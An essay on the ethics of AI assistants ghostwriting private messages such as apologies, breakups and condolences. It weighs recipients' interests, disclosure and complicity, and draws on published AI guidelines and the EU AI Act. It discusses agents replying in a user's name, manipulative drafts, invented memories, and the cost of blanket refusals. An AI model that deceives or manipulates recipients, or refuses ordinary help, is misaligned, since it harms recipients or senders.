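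There is little direct evidence on how well AI-written private messages manipulate people. Cheng and colleagues cite a study in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Ibrahim and colleagues cite marketing research in which flattery still influenced people who recognized it as insincere. Neither the study nor the marketing research tested messages from a partner, whom the recipient knows well and can question.

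If these findings apply to private messages, disclosure would protect recipients against some kinds of influence better than others. In the experiments with the imaginary friend John, an AI label made an apology weaker evidence that he was warm. A label may protect a recipient much less against a message that makes her feel guilty or afraid, because such a message can influence her without convincing her that the sender is warm.

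The chat history that helps an assistant write a fitting apology would also help it write a manipulative one. The history may show which arguments the recipient gives in to, what she is ashamed of and how long she usually stays angry. A partner of ten years already knows these things, but he may not have noticed the pattern or been able to use it.

Careful wording can also protect the sender. One of Fu's interviewees, whose ex yelled and snapped, said the change in tone "would freak me out". Another found it physically safer to break up by text and valued the time to decide what to say. An assistant that helps such a person write "Please don't contact me again" isn't manipulating anyone, although the message is one-sided and the recipient will probably dislike it. Time also mentions people using AI to set boundaries they had never been able to put into words.

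### When messages sound alike

Recipients also lose information about the sender's feelings when many messages have the same tone. Suppose a man usually texts his girlfriend in short lowercase fragments. One day he sends her three full paragraphs, and she can tell that he is worried about losing her. If ChatGPT then starts writing three calm paragraphs for him after every disagreement, she can no longer tell from the length and tone which disagreements matter to him.

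She may be certain that he regrets both forgetting the dinner and leaving dishes in the sink, but still be unable to tell from his messages that he regrets one much more than the other. She may also miss the jokes, private words and odd phrasing that made his apologies sound like him.

Wang and Luppi connect the smooth, therapeutic style of many AI drafts to one largely English-speaking, middle-class culture. They worry that millions of apologies may come to be written with the same few models. They also cite a study by Brailas and Tsolakis in which people noticed that ChatGPT's relationship advice followed a template.

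Some of Fu's interviewees had similar doubts. One said that everybody texts differently and that some communities have their own styles, which AI might not pick up on. The same person's breakup had involved religious differences, and they did not expect AI trained mostly on other people's experiences to understand it. Another thought that AI had a Western bias. If they are right, a recipient from a non-Western culture may get a message that sounds cold or oddly formal, even though the sender asked for a warm one.

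A standard style has some advantages. "I felt hurt when you didn't call" is usually easier to hear than "You never think about anyone but yourself," even if the recipient has read many similar sentences. Sameness matters less in a message about who will pick up the children than in a love letter. Wang and Luppi suggest that awkward, unassisted messages could become a new sign of authenticity, but they found no evidence of this yet. Even if that happened, senders could presumably ask an assistant to write awkwardly.

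### Breakups

People ending a relationship have good reasons to want help, and the person they leave may benefit from it. In late 2023, Fu and colleagues interviewed people about breakups, including twelve who had ended a romantic relationship and nine who had ended a close friendship. The researchers recruited participants through their university and professional networks, and most were aged 18 to 29. Participants described real breakups but mostly imagined how AI might have helped, and they did not test any tools.

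Many interviewees had wanted an honest second opinion before a breakup. One found out that nobody had liked her boyfriend, but "nobody would tell me that until after I broke up with him". Several thought that AI could be more neutral than friends. One complained that friends "often only get one side of the story" and expected a more straightforward view from AI. But an assistant normally gets only one side too, and can get the other only from the user. Another interviewee made the more modest suggestion that AI ask questions to help her see for herself that the man was wrong for her.

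During the breakup, the most common problem was being clear without being cruel. One participant talked in circles with a partner until three in the morning and thought being direct would have been better. Another came across as harsher than intended, and the friend became angry and stopped talking. A third regretted sending eight or nine frustrated texts. Participants hoped AI could help them be direct while considering the other person's feelings.

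The person receiving a breakup message could gain a lot if the sender uses an AI assistant to write it. An interviewee whose friend had cut off contact described being left alone with anger, sadness and "a bit of self-hate", with no way to respond. A short AI-assisted message that ended the friendship clearly and gave the real reason would probably have been kinder than silence. An assistant might also persuade a sender to remove an insult that the recipient would remember for years.

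An assistant that makes a breakup message gentler may also make it less clear. "I need some space to focus on myself" is softer than "I don't want to be with you anymore," but it may leave the recipient waiting for a call. She may be better off with the harsher sentence. The sender is a poor judge of this because the vague version also spares him a painful conversation.

Some interviewees did not want AI to write anything for them. One said that even if a breakup message was hard to write, "it's my stuff". Another felt that the words she chose in the moment were her most honest. Many believed that people deserve to hear about a breakup in person, and one felt guilty for having ended a relationship by text. A well-written message could make it easier for senders to avoid that conversation.

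Tseng and Liang (2026), in *Chat, Should I Leave Him?*, studied people who already use AI for relationship advice. They collected 90 prompts from 25 people and interviewed 17. These users tried to benefit from AI advice while managing risks such as sycophancy and overreliance, and they had developed prompting tactics to work around the AI's limits.

These tactics might work better than warning labels because they can change the answer itself, not just what the user thinks of it. A woman drafting a breakup message could ask, "How would this sound to him?" and might find that the draft blames him for everything. But the assistant would have to guess his reaction from her description of him, so if she has described him as selfish, it may predict a selfish reaction.

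Wang and Luppi report that participants in that study also worried that AI could "put words in users' mouths" and convince them that they felt more or less than they did. In a breakup, this could harm both people. A woman who is only tired of arguing may read in a draft that she has been "unhappy for a long time", decide this is true and send it. Her partner would then think back over the last year and wonder when she stopped loving him.

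Fu and colleagues warn that an always supportive chatbot may act like an echo chamber, confirming a user's mistaken ideas about a partner before a breakup. But some relationships should end, and someone whose friends have urged her to stay may benefit from hearing that her complaints are serious. An assistant that has heard only one side cannot easily tell these cases apart.

### Couples who use an assistant together

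Many of these problems are smaller when both people take part in the conversation. When the couple had ChatGPT "translate" their argument about chores, each could hear what the other told it and correct any mistakes. Each also knew who had written a message and what the other was sharing with OpenAI.

Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025) describes another couple. The writer turned to ChatGPT as a mediator after she accused her new boyfriend, David, of giving in to anxious thoughts. She is practical and direct, while he is more contemplative, and she thought their different styles were making the argument worse.

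Some of Fu's interviewees had wanted a mediator during their breakups. One said that having someone listen to the discussion would have been "protective for me". Another thought AI might help consider both perspectives without being too hard on either person. Simmel wrote that an impartial mediator helps by taking the emotion out of conflicting claims and stating them neutrally. This is useful in an argument about chores, but it may be less useful when one person needs to hear how badly they hurt the other.

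Sharing an assistant doesn't make the two people equal. One of them may type faster, explain things better or have been the one who suggested ChatGPT. If they use an account in which one partner has complained about the other for months, and the assistant draws on those conversations, it starts with that partner's side of the story. A partner may also agree to take part only to avoid another argument. If one partner is afraid of the other, she may not dare to correct the other's version of events, even though she can see it.

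Being open about using AI isn't enough either. Wang and Luppi cite a case from Tseng and Liang's study in which each partner consulted their own AI, until one announced, "my AI says you've been a bad boyfriend". He knew she had used AI, but he had no part in the conversation that produced this judgment. He could have asked his own AI for a different one, but each answer would still have been based on only one partner's account.

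## What an assistant should weigh when asked to write to someone else

The man whose partner's AI called him a bad boyfriend at least knew that it had judged him, but most recipients don't know there is a judgment to answer. The assistant works for the sender, who gives the instructions and decides whether to send the result. It can't ask the recipient for their side or check whether the sender's story is true.

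When a man asks for help apologizing to a woman for missing dinner, the assistant can choose wording that would be fair to her even if his account is incomplete. "I forgot our dinner, and you sat there waiting for me" is true whether he has forgotten one dinner or three. "This isn't like me" is false if it was the third, and nothing he typed supports it. The assistant should be as careful with sentences about her. "I know you've been under a lot of stress" may be accurate and kind, or it may dismiss a fair complaint as a symptom of stress.

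The assistant also can't tell an honest sender from a dishonest one. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, recommends that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same request and look for the response that would work best across all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want a text asking an ex to meet, and 20 of those exes have asked for no more contact. Refusing every request would fail 980 people to stop 20, while drafting every text would help those 20 write more polished messages to people who don't want to hear from them. Asking "Has she told you not to contact her?" would take the other 980 a few seconds and stop any of the 20 who answer truthfully or reconsider.

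### Replying live in the sender's name

When an assistant drafts a message, the sender can read it, delete what is false and decide whether to send the rest. What he sends becomes his own assertion. An AI agent with access to his messages can instead reply by itself, perhaps while he is asleep, to a recipient who believes she is talking to him.

This is worse for her than a ghostwritten letter in several ways. She may confide something that he doesn't read until the next day, if at all. The agent may promise that he will come to her mother's funeral. And if she writes at two in the morning that she can't go on, the agent may send three calm paragraphs when he would have called her or driven over.

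She might also ask, "Is this really you?" If the software only drafts messages, the man has to decide whether to lie to her, but a live agent has to answer her itself, and any answer that keeps up the pretense deceives her directly. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. That protects a recipient who thinks to ask, but Zhu and Molnar's experiments suggest that few would.

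An agent should identify itself in its first message. Few people would object to "This is his AI assistant. He's driving and will be 20 minutes late." If the recipient then brings up the state of their relationship, the agent should tell her that he will reply personally, and then make sure he sees what she wrote.

If a boyfriend approves each suggested reply with one tap but has stopped reading them, his girlfriend is in nearly the same position as someone talking to an agent, even though the assistant is formally only writing drafts. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, lists sending an email among the actions that can be hard or impossible to reverse, and asks for extra care with them. An app could at least block personal replies that its user has not opened.

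### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic released *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026. In the web edition, the company calls the document the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and says that it directly shapes the model's behavior through training. OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI revised the document because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. A request to write to an absent partner is often such a situation. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as the documents describe.

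Both documents give some weight to people outside the conversation. Anthropic wants Claude to meet the standards of a conscientious professional, which include not harming or deceiving third parties on behalf of the people it works for. OpenAI built its new Spec on five values: staying faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social norms. The people affected by a breakup text plainly include its recipient.

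It is less clear how firmly this protects her. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of OpenAI's rules remain defaults that users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that OpenAI also lowered its principle on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override.

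The ranking of instructions also has an odd consequence for recipients. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI gave quoted text no authority over the model, and Mowshowitz reports that the hierarchy is fundamentally unchanged. The rule makes sense because otherwise anyone could plant commands in a document for the model to obey. But suppose the man pastes in an angry text from his girlfriend that ends with "and don't get ChatGPT to answer this." Her sentence does not bind the model, but it is still excellent evidence of what she expects from him, and a model that considers the people affected should point that out before it drafts anything.

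Both companies' honesty rules mainly cover what the model itself asserts. Anthropic's apply to Claude's sincere assertions, so Claude does not lie by writing a persuasive essay or playing a character at a user's request. Anthropic calls such speech "performative assertions", a term Mowshowitz discusses in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. A ghostwritten apology only partly fits this category, because the sender knows that Claude is not speaking for itself but the recipient doesn't know that there is a performance. The apology then has to be judged by the standard about deceiving third parties, which leaves open whether silence about Claude's help is a deception. Under OpenAI's new Spec, as Newsroom America summarizes it, the model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about, whereas "I've been thinking about you all week" in a man's text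 to his girlfriend is a statement about the man.

The rules on manipulation leave a similar gap. Anthropic forbids Claude to influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing its influence. If these rules applied to drafts, they would prohibit a message designed to frighten someone who fears abandonment. But the wording mainly concerns Claude's own influence, and a draft reaches the recipient through someone else.

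OpenAI's red lines, which Mowshowitz says the company left unchanged, rule out using its AI for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation". "Targeted" could cover a man frightening his partner, but OpenAI may have had larger campaigns in mind, since the phrase appears beside participation in civic life in a principle about humanity's control over AI. Another red line commits the company to protecting people's privacy "in their interactions with AI", but a woman whose boyfriend pastes her texts into ChatGPT has had no such interaction. Mowshowitz also reports that the new Spec puts more emphasis on not exposing private personal information, which fits her case better.

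In a passage of the new Spec quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI writes that a user might on reflection regret sending an angry email. GPT can raise this and help the user think, but it should not treat its guess about what he will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". This will spare some recipients an insult, but the example offers no protection to a recipient whose sender would happily send the same email a week later.

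Recipients may benefit more from another change. Newsroom America reports that users can explicitly ask the model to take a particular perspective, but that the model should not infer one from what it thinks they want to hear. For example, a man who asks for "a reply" to his girlfriend has not asked the model to agree that she overreacted.

Mowshowitz mainly criticizes the new Spec because many of its examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. Private messages raise many such cases. For example, none of the principles above settles whether an assistant should mention disclosure to a husband who asks it to write his anniversary card for the fifth year in a row.

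### When supplying the words makes the assistant complicit

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), argue that a person's blame for contributing to someone else's wrong depends on how bad the wrong is, how much the contribution matters, whether the person contributes voluntarily and knowingly, and whether they share the wrongdoer's purpose. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), puts more weight on intentional participation. He holds that someone who knowingly takes part in a collective wrong can be accountable for it even if it would have happened without them, as with a single airman in the firebombing of Dresden.

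An AI assistant may not be able to deserve blame, but the same questions are still useful for deciding how it should behave. They also apply unchanged to the people who design it.

The most important factor is what the assistant knows about whether the user intends to deceive the recipient. A man who asks for help writing an apology to his girlfriend usually doesn't mention whether he will tell her about the AI, and he might show her the whole chat. An assistant that helps him is not joining in a deception, because it has no good reason to think he is planning one. If he writes, "She'd be furious if she knew I used AI, so make it sound like I struggled over this," the assistant has evidence that she expects him to write it himself and that he wants to mislead her. "Make it sound like me" is a more innocent request, since most people who write that just dislike the way chatbots write.

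Catholic moral theology separates formal cooperation, in which a helper shares the wrongdoer's intention, from material cooperation, in which the helper foresees the wrong without intending it. Material cooperation can be justified by a good enough reason. Drafting an ordinary apology is at most material cooperation, and helping two people make up is a good reason. Adding a false claim, on request, that the sender had a sleepless night is much closer to formal cooperation, because the claim's only use is to deceive the recipient.

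The assistant's contribution to a falsehood also varies. A lie is still the sender's own if the assistant only corrects its spelling, but the assistant is the source if it invents a detail nobody asked for, which the sender may then pass on without noticing. The case for a strict rule is clearest for invented details, and such a rule would not restrict an honest sender.

A refusal makes less difference if the sender can get the same text from another chatbot, but that is a poor excuse for a developer to knowingly help mislead a recipient. It would be just as poor an excuse for a locksmith who opens a house for a burglar because the next locksmith would have done it. A developer also can't escape responsibility by building an assistant that never asks questions, because the developer already knows that some recipients will be misled about something important, even if it can't tell which ones.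 A knife manufacturer knows something comparable about its customers, but it has no easy way to separate cooks from attackers, whereas an assistant can ask the sender a question.

### The recipient's interests in order of weight

An assistant should weigh each of the recipient's interests by how badly she could be hurt, whether anyone could undo the damage, and whether she could protect herself. By these standards, her interests rank roughly as follows.

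1. **Safety from harassment and coercion.** Threats, unwanted contact after she has refused it, and pressure for sex or money can do severe and permanent harm. Better wording makes these messages more effective, and telling her that an AI wrote them doesn't help her.
2. **Freedom from false facts and manipulation.** She decides whether to forgive, stay or lend money partly on the basis of what she reads. She may be able to check some facts, but she can't check what he feels, and she may act before she learns the truth.
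3. **Privacy.** She didn't agree to share her texts and can't take them back. In most cases nothing visible will follow. By the time an assistant can consider this interest, the sender has often pasted her message in already, so its remaining duty is to use only what the reply needs and to keep her secrets out of other conversations.
4. **Knowing who is speaking.** This affects how she interprets everything else in the message. It ranks lower because it matters very little for light editing, because she can ask, and because the sender can still tell her later.
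5. **Receiving a considered message.** She may reasonably hope that he thought about her. An assistant can encourage him to do so but can't do it for him, and people are free to send each other hasty birthday greetings.

Many recipients would put the fourth interest above the third. The wife in the Reddit thread probably cared more about who wrote her cards than about which company had stored her texts. The order compares serious violations of each interest, so a grave violation of a lower one can outweigh a trivial violation of a higher one. The wife's case also involved more than the fourth interest, because she had been judging her marriage by apologies that gave her a false picture of her husband. Live replies involve both the third and fourth interests, because the recipient confides in a machine when she doesn't know who is speaking.

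The sender has interests too. The relationship is partly his, and he is entitled to send a blunt or unwise message. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. An assistant that takes it upon itself to protect the recipient runs a similar risk, with even less information. The sender is also entitled to privacy. Someone with dyslexia shouldn't have to disclose it to get help with a love letter, and a grieving friend shouldn't have to prove that he tried to write alone. Many senders would write nothing without help.

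These reasons will usually outweigh the recipient's interest in a considered message and often her interest in knowing about the AI. They rarely justify lying to her about something important and never justify harassing her.

An assistant should put safety first, regardless of whose safety is at stake. A woman leaving a violent man may want to tell him that she is staying with a cousin in another state when she is actually across town. Her safety outweighs his interest in accurate facts, so an assistant should not refuse to write the sentence just because it is false.

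### Five policies

A developer could have an assistant respond to requests for personal messages in at least five ways.

| Policy | Effect on the sender | Effect on the recipient | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft silently | Gets fast, private help | Gets a clearer message, but no protection against false beliefs | Serious apologies, and any request with gaps that the AI fills by guessing |
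| Ask questions first | Spends more time and does more of the thinking | Gets more of his own reasons and memories | Senders who answer carelessly, or need only one line |
| Suggest disclosure | Considers a choice he may have overlooked | May learn how he wrote the message | Senders who ignore it, and messages where the help hardly matters |
| Label automatically | Loses control over what he reveals | Learns that AI took part, but not how much | Copied text, disabled senders and dangerous recipients |
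| Refuse | Gets no help | Gets his own words or nothing | Senders who can't write well, or who just open another chatbot |

An assistant is right to draft a text about picking up the children without comment. This approach works worst when the sender gives one line of instruction and the assistant has to supply the reasons, feelings and memories. The message may then read better than anything the sender could have written, yet contain almost none of the sender's own thoughts or feelings.

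The assistant can address that problem by asking questions. Before drafting the apology for the forgotten dinner, it might ask the man what the evening had meant to his girlfriend. He might then remember the work trip she turned down, which she hadn't mentioned in her text. The apology would include something only he could have known to add, and he would have spent a minute thinking about her.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, forgiveness was worth 10 to a sender who cared and 4 to one who did not, and an AI draft took only 1 unit of effort. If answering the assistant's questions raised the effort to 5, the caring sender would still gain 5 by apologizing, while the uncaring one would lose 1. Only the caring sender would then apologize, so the recipient could again tell the two apart. But the uncaring sender can switch to an assistant that asks nothing, or have a second chatbot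 answer the questions, and the recipient can't see whether he did. Questions will therefore improve an apology's content more reliably than they restore its value as proof that the sender cares.

Too many questions would drive people away, and someone who has just lost a friend may not have the energy to answer them. One or two are usually enough. The assistant can also write a plain draft from what the person has told it and attach a single question, such as "Is there something she gave up for that evening?"

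Suggesting disclosure makes sense when the assistant has written most of a message whose value depends on the sender's own effort. The suggestion works best when the assistant offers wording, such as "I made notes, and ChatGPT helped me phrase them." Disclosing still carries the disclosure penalty, so many senders will decline. If the assistant repeated the suggestion after every text, senders would soon ignore it.

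An automatic label takes that decision away from him. It could be a line at the bottom of the message, like "Sent from my iPhone," but anyone who copied the text into another app could leave the label out. The same label would also apply to a message with one corrected comma and to a fully ghostwritten love letter. A developer could set a threshold by word count, but that might label a man who dictated pages of his own thoughts and miss someone who copied a single powerful sentence from the chatbot. Labels suit live agents much better, because the software sends the messages itself and clearly chose the words.

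Refusal protects the recipient if the sender then writes something himself. People who write easily would hardly notice a general refusal, so the burden would fall on those who find writing difficult, and some of their recipients would get no apology or condolence. Refusal is justified for threats, for contact the recipient has clearly rejected, and for a material lie meant to get something from her. Even then, the assistant can often help with a different message.

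The best default is for an assistant to draft routine messages without comment, but to ask a question or two before drafting an important personal message if the sender has given it little information. If it ends up writing most of an important message, it should mention once that the sender could tell the recipient about the AI's help. The assistant has to recognize which messages are important for this to work, and it will sometimes lecture a couple who agreed years ago that AI help is fine. That does little harm if the sender can turn off the reminder.

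### Whether the law requires disclosure

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, hardly apply to private messages. They were originally due to take effect on August 2, 2026.

The first duty falls on providers, the companies that develop AI systems or have them developed. If a system is intended to interact directly with people, its provider must design it so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. When a man asks ChatGPT to write an apology to his girlfriend, he interacts with the system, while she only reads the text he sends.

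Live replies are different because a product built to chat with someone's dating app matches interacts with those matches directly. Its provider therefore appears to have a duty to make sure they know they are talking to an AI. This duty is less certain for a general-purpose agent that a user has set up to answer his girlfriend, because the provider may not have intended that use.

Article 50 also requires certain users of AI, whom the Act calls deployers, to disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text. The text duty applies to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, so it does not cover a love letter. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities, so Article 50 does not require the man to tell his girlfriend anything.

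Providers of systems that generate text must also mark the text itself in a machine-readable way, except for standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter the user's input. A complete AI-written apology seems to fall under this rule. But the mark is meant for software, so the girlfriend would see nothing unless her phone checked for it.

Short texts are also hard to mark. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the model slightly favors a changing "green" set of words. If half of all words are green by chance, a detector that finds *G* green words among *T* calculates

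z = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

A higher score means chance is a less likely explanation. Suppose 65% of the words in an AI-written message are green. In a 60-word apology, that is 39 words, and the score is 9 / 3.87, or about 2.3. Roughly 1 in 100 human-written messages of that length would score as high, and the evidence becomes weaker if the man rewrites half of the apology. In a 600-word letter with the same share of green words, the score is about 7.3, which chance would almost never produce.

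American law has similar limits. California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019, applies to bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It would not cover a man who uses a bot only to court someone on a dating app. Other laws may still apply, since a threat can be a crime regardless of who or what wrote it.

### An apology from someone who feels no remorse

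Suppose a man writes, "I need an apology to my sister for skipping her wedding. I'm not sorry, I just want Mom to stop calling." An assistant usually doesn't know whether the sender is sorry, which excuses it if the apology it writes is false. Here the man has said he isn't sorry, so the assistant would know that the usual apology was false.

The assistant can begin by asking whether he regrets any part of what happened. People who would make the same choice again are often sorry that it hurt someone. If he is sorry, he can honestly write, "I know it hurt you that I wasn't there, and I'm sorry about that." If he regrets nothing, the assistant can still help him acknowledge the facts and offer something, such as "I missed your wedding, and you had asked me months ahead. I don't want us to stop talking over it. Can I take you both to dinner?"

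His sister may still read remorse into the draft even though its sentences are accurate, but the draft doesn't give her a reason to. If the man insists on "I've felt sick about it ever since," the assistant should decline to write that sentence, explain why, and still offer the rest.

One objection is that refusing to write the sentence penalizes candor. A man who had kept quiet about his feelings would have got it, and this one will learn to keep quiet next time. Every rule that depends on what the assistant has been told has this problem, including the rules that human professionals follow. But if the assistant ignored what he said, it would knowingly be writing a lie to a particular person about something she cares about.

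Whether an assistant should write an apology for someone who feels no remorse can depend on why they feel none. A woman may feel none because she did nothing wrong, and want to apologize because her husband becomes dangerous when she doesn't. A false apology may keep her safe that night. The assistant should write it, and ask whether she is safe and would like help finding a domestic violence service.

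### A breakup message to a partner who may be at risk

Suppose a woman wants to break up with her boyfriend by text tonight and mentions that he once threatened to kill himself if she left. He may be in real danger, using the threat to keep her, or both. The assistant can't tell which, but it can give sensible help without knowing.

The assistant should first ask her whether her boyfriend has said anything like this recently and whether she thinks he might act on it now. If so, she should call emergency services before the assistant drafts anything. If the danger is less immediate, the timing and the people around him matter more than the wording. She could wait until the next day, when his brother can be with him, and include the number of a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States. Telling the brother reveals something private about her boyfriend, but keeping him safe matters more.

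The message should be short and unmistakable, and it shouldn't list his faults or hint that she might come back. For example, she could write, "I'm ending our relationship, and I won't change my mind. I'm worried about how you'll feel tonight, so I've asked your brother to come over." A softer message that left him hoping could prolong the crisis for both of them.

An assistant could also fail her. If it refused because the subject is dangerous, she would have to write alone or stay. If it urged her to wait until he was stable, it would help his threat work. She can take reasonable steps to protect him, but she isn't responsible for keeping him alive by staying with him. If he has ever been violent, the usual advice to break up in person is wrong for her, and the assistant should help her plan her own safety first.

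Disclosure matters little here, because he doesn't need to know tonight that ChatGPT was used, and a note about it at the end of the message might seem contemptuous. But he might write back in desperation, so no agent should answer his replies in her name.

### A condolence that needs an invented memory

Suppose a man writes, "My coworker's father died. Write her something warm, with a nice memory of him," but supplies no memory. An assistant that follows the instruction literally has to make one up, and would be the author of the falsehood. The man may have wanted only a sample to replace with a real memory, but then send the message unchanged because he is in a hurry.

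The obvious response is to ask the user whether he ever met his coworker's father and what she has said about him. If she used to repeat her father's terrible puns at lunch, the note can mention that specific, true detail and make clear how he knows it: "I never met your dad, but I heard a lot of his puns from you, and I always hoped there'd be another one."

An assistant writing a condolence note can easily invent a memory for the sender, even from an accurate fact. If a man pastes in the obituary of his coworker's father, and it mentions that the father baked bread every Sunday, the assistant could write, "I'll always remember his Sunday bread," though the man never described such a memory. Leaving a bracketed blank for the man to fill in is more honest, but he might forget and send his grieving coworker a template.

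He might answer, "Just make something up, she'll never know." An invented story might well comfort her that evening, but she might also repeat it at the memorial, or ask him a month later what else her father said that day. The assistant should leave the story out and help him write something true. If he has no memories to share, he can write that he is sorry and will cover her shifts until she comes back.
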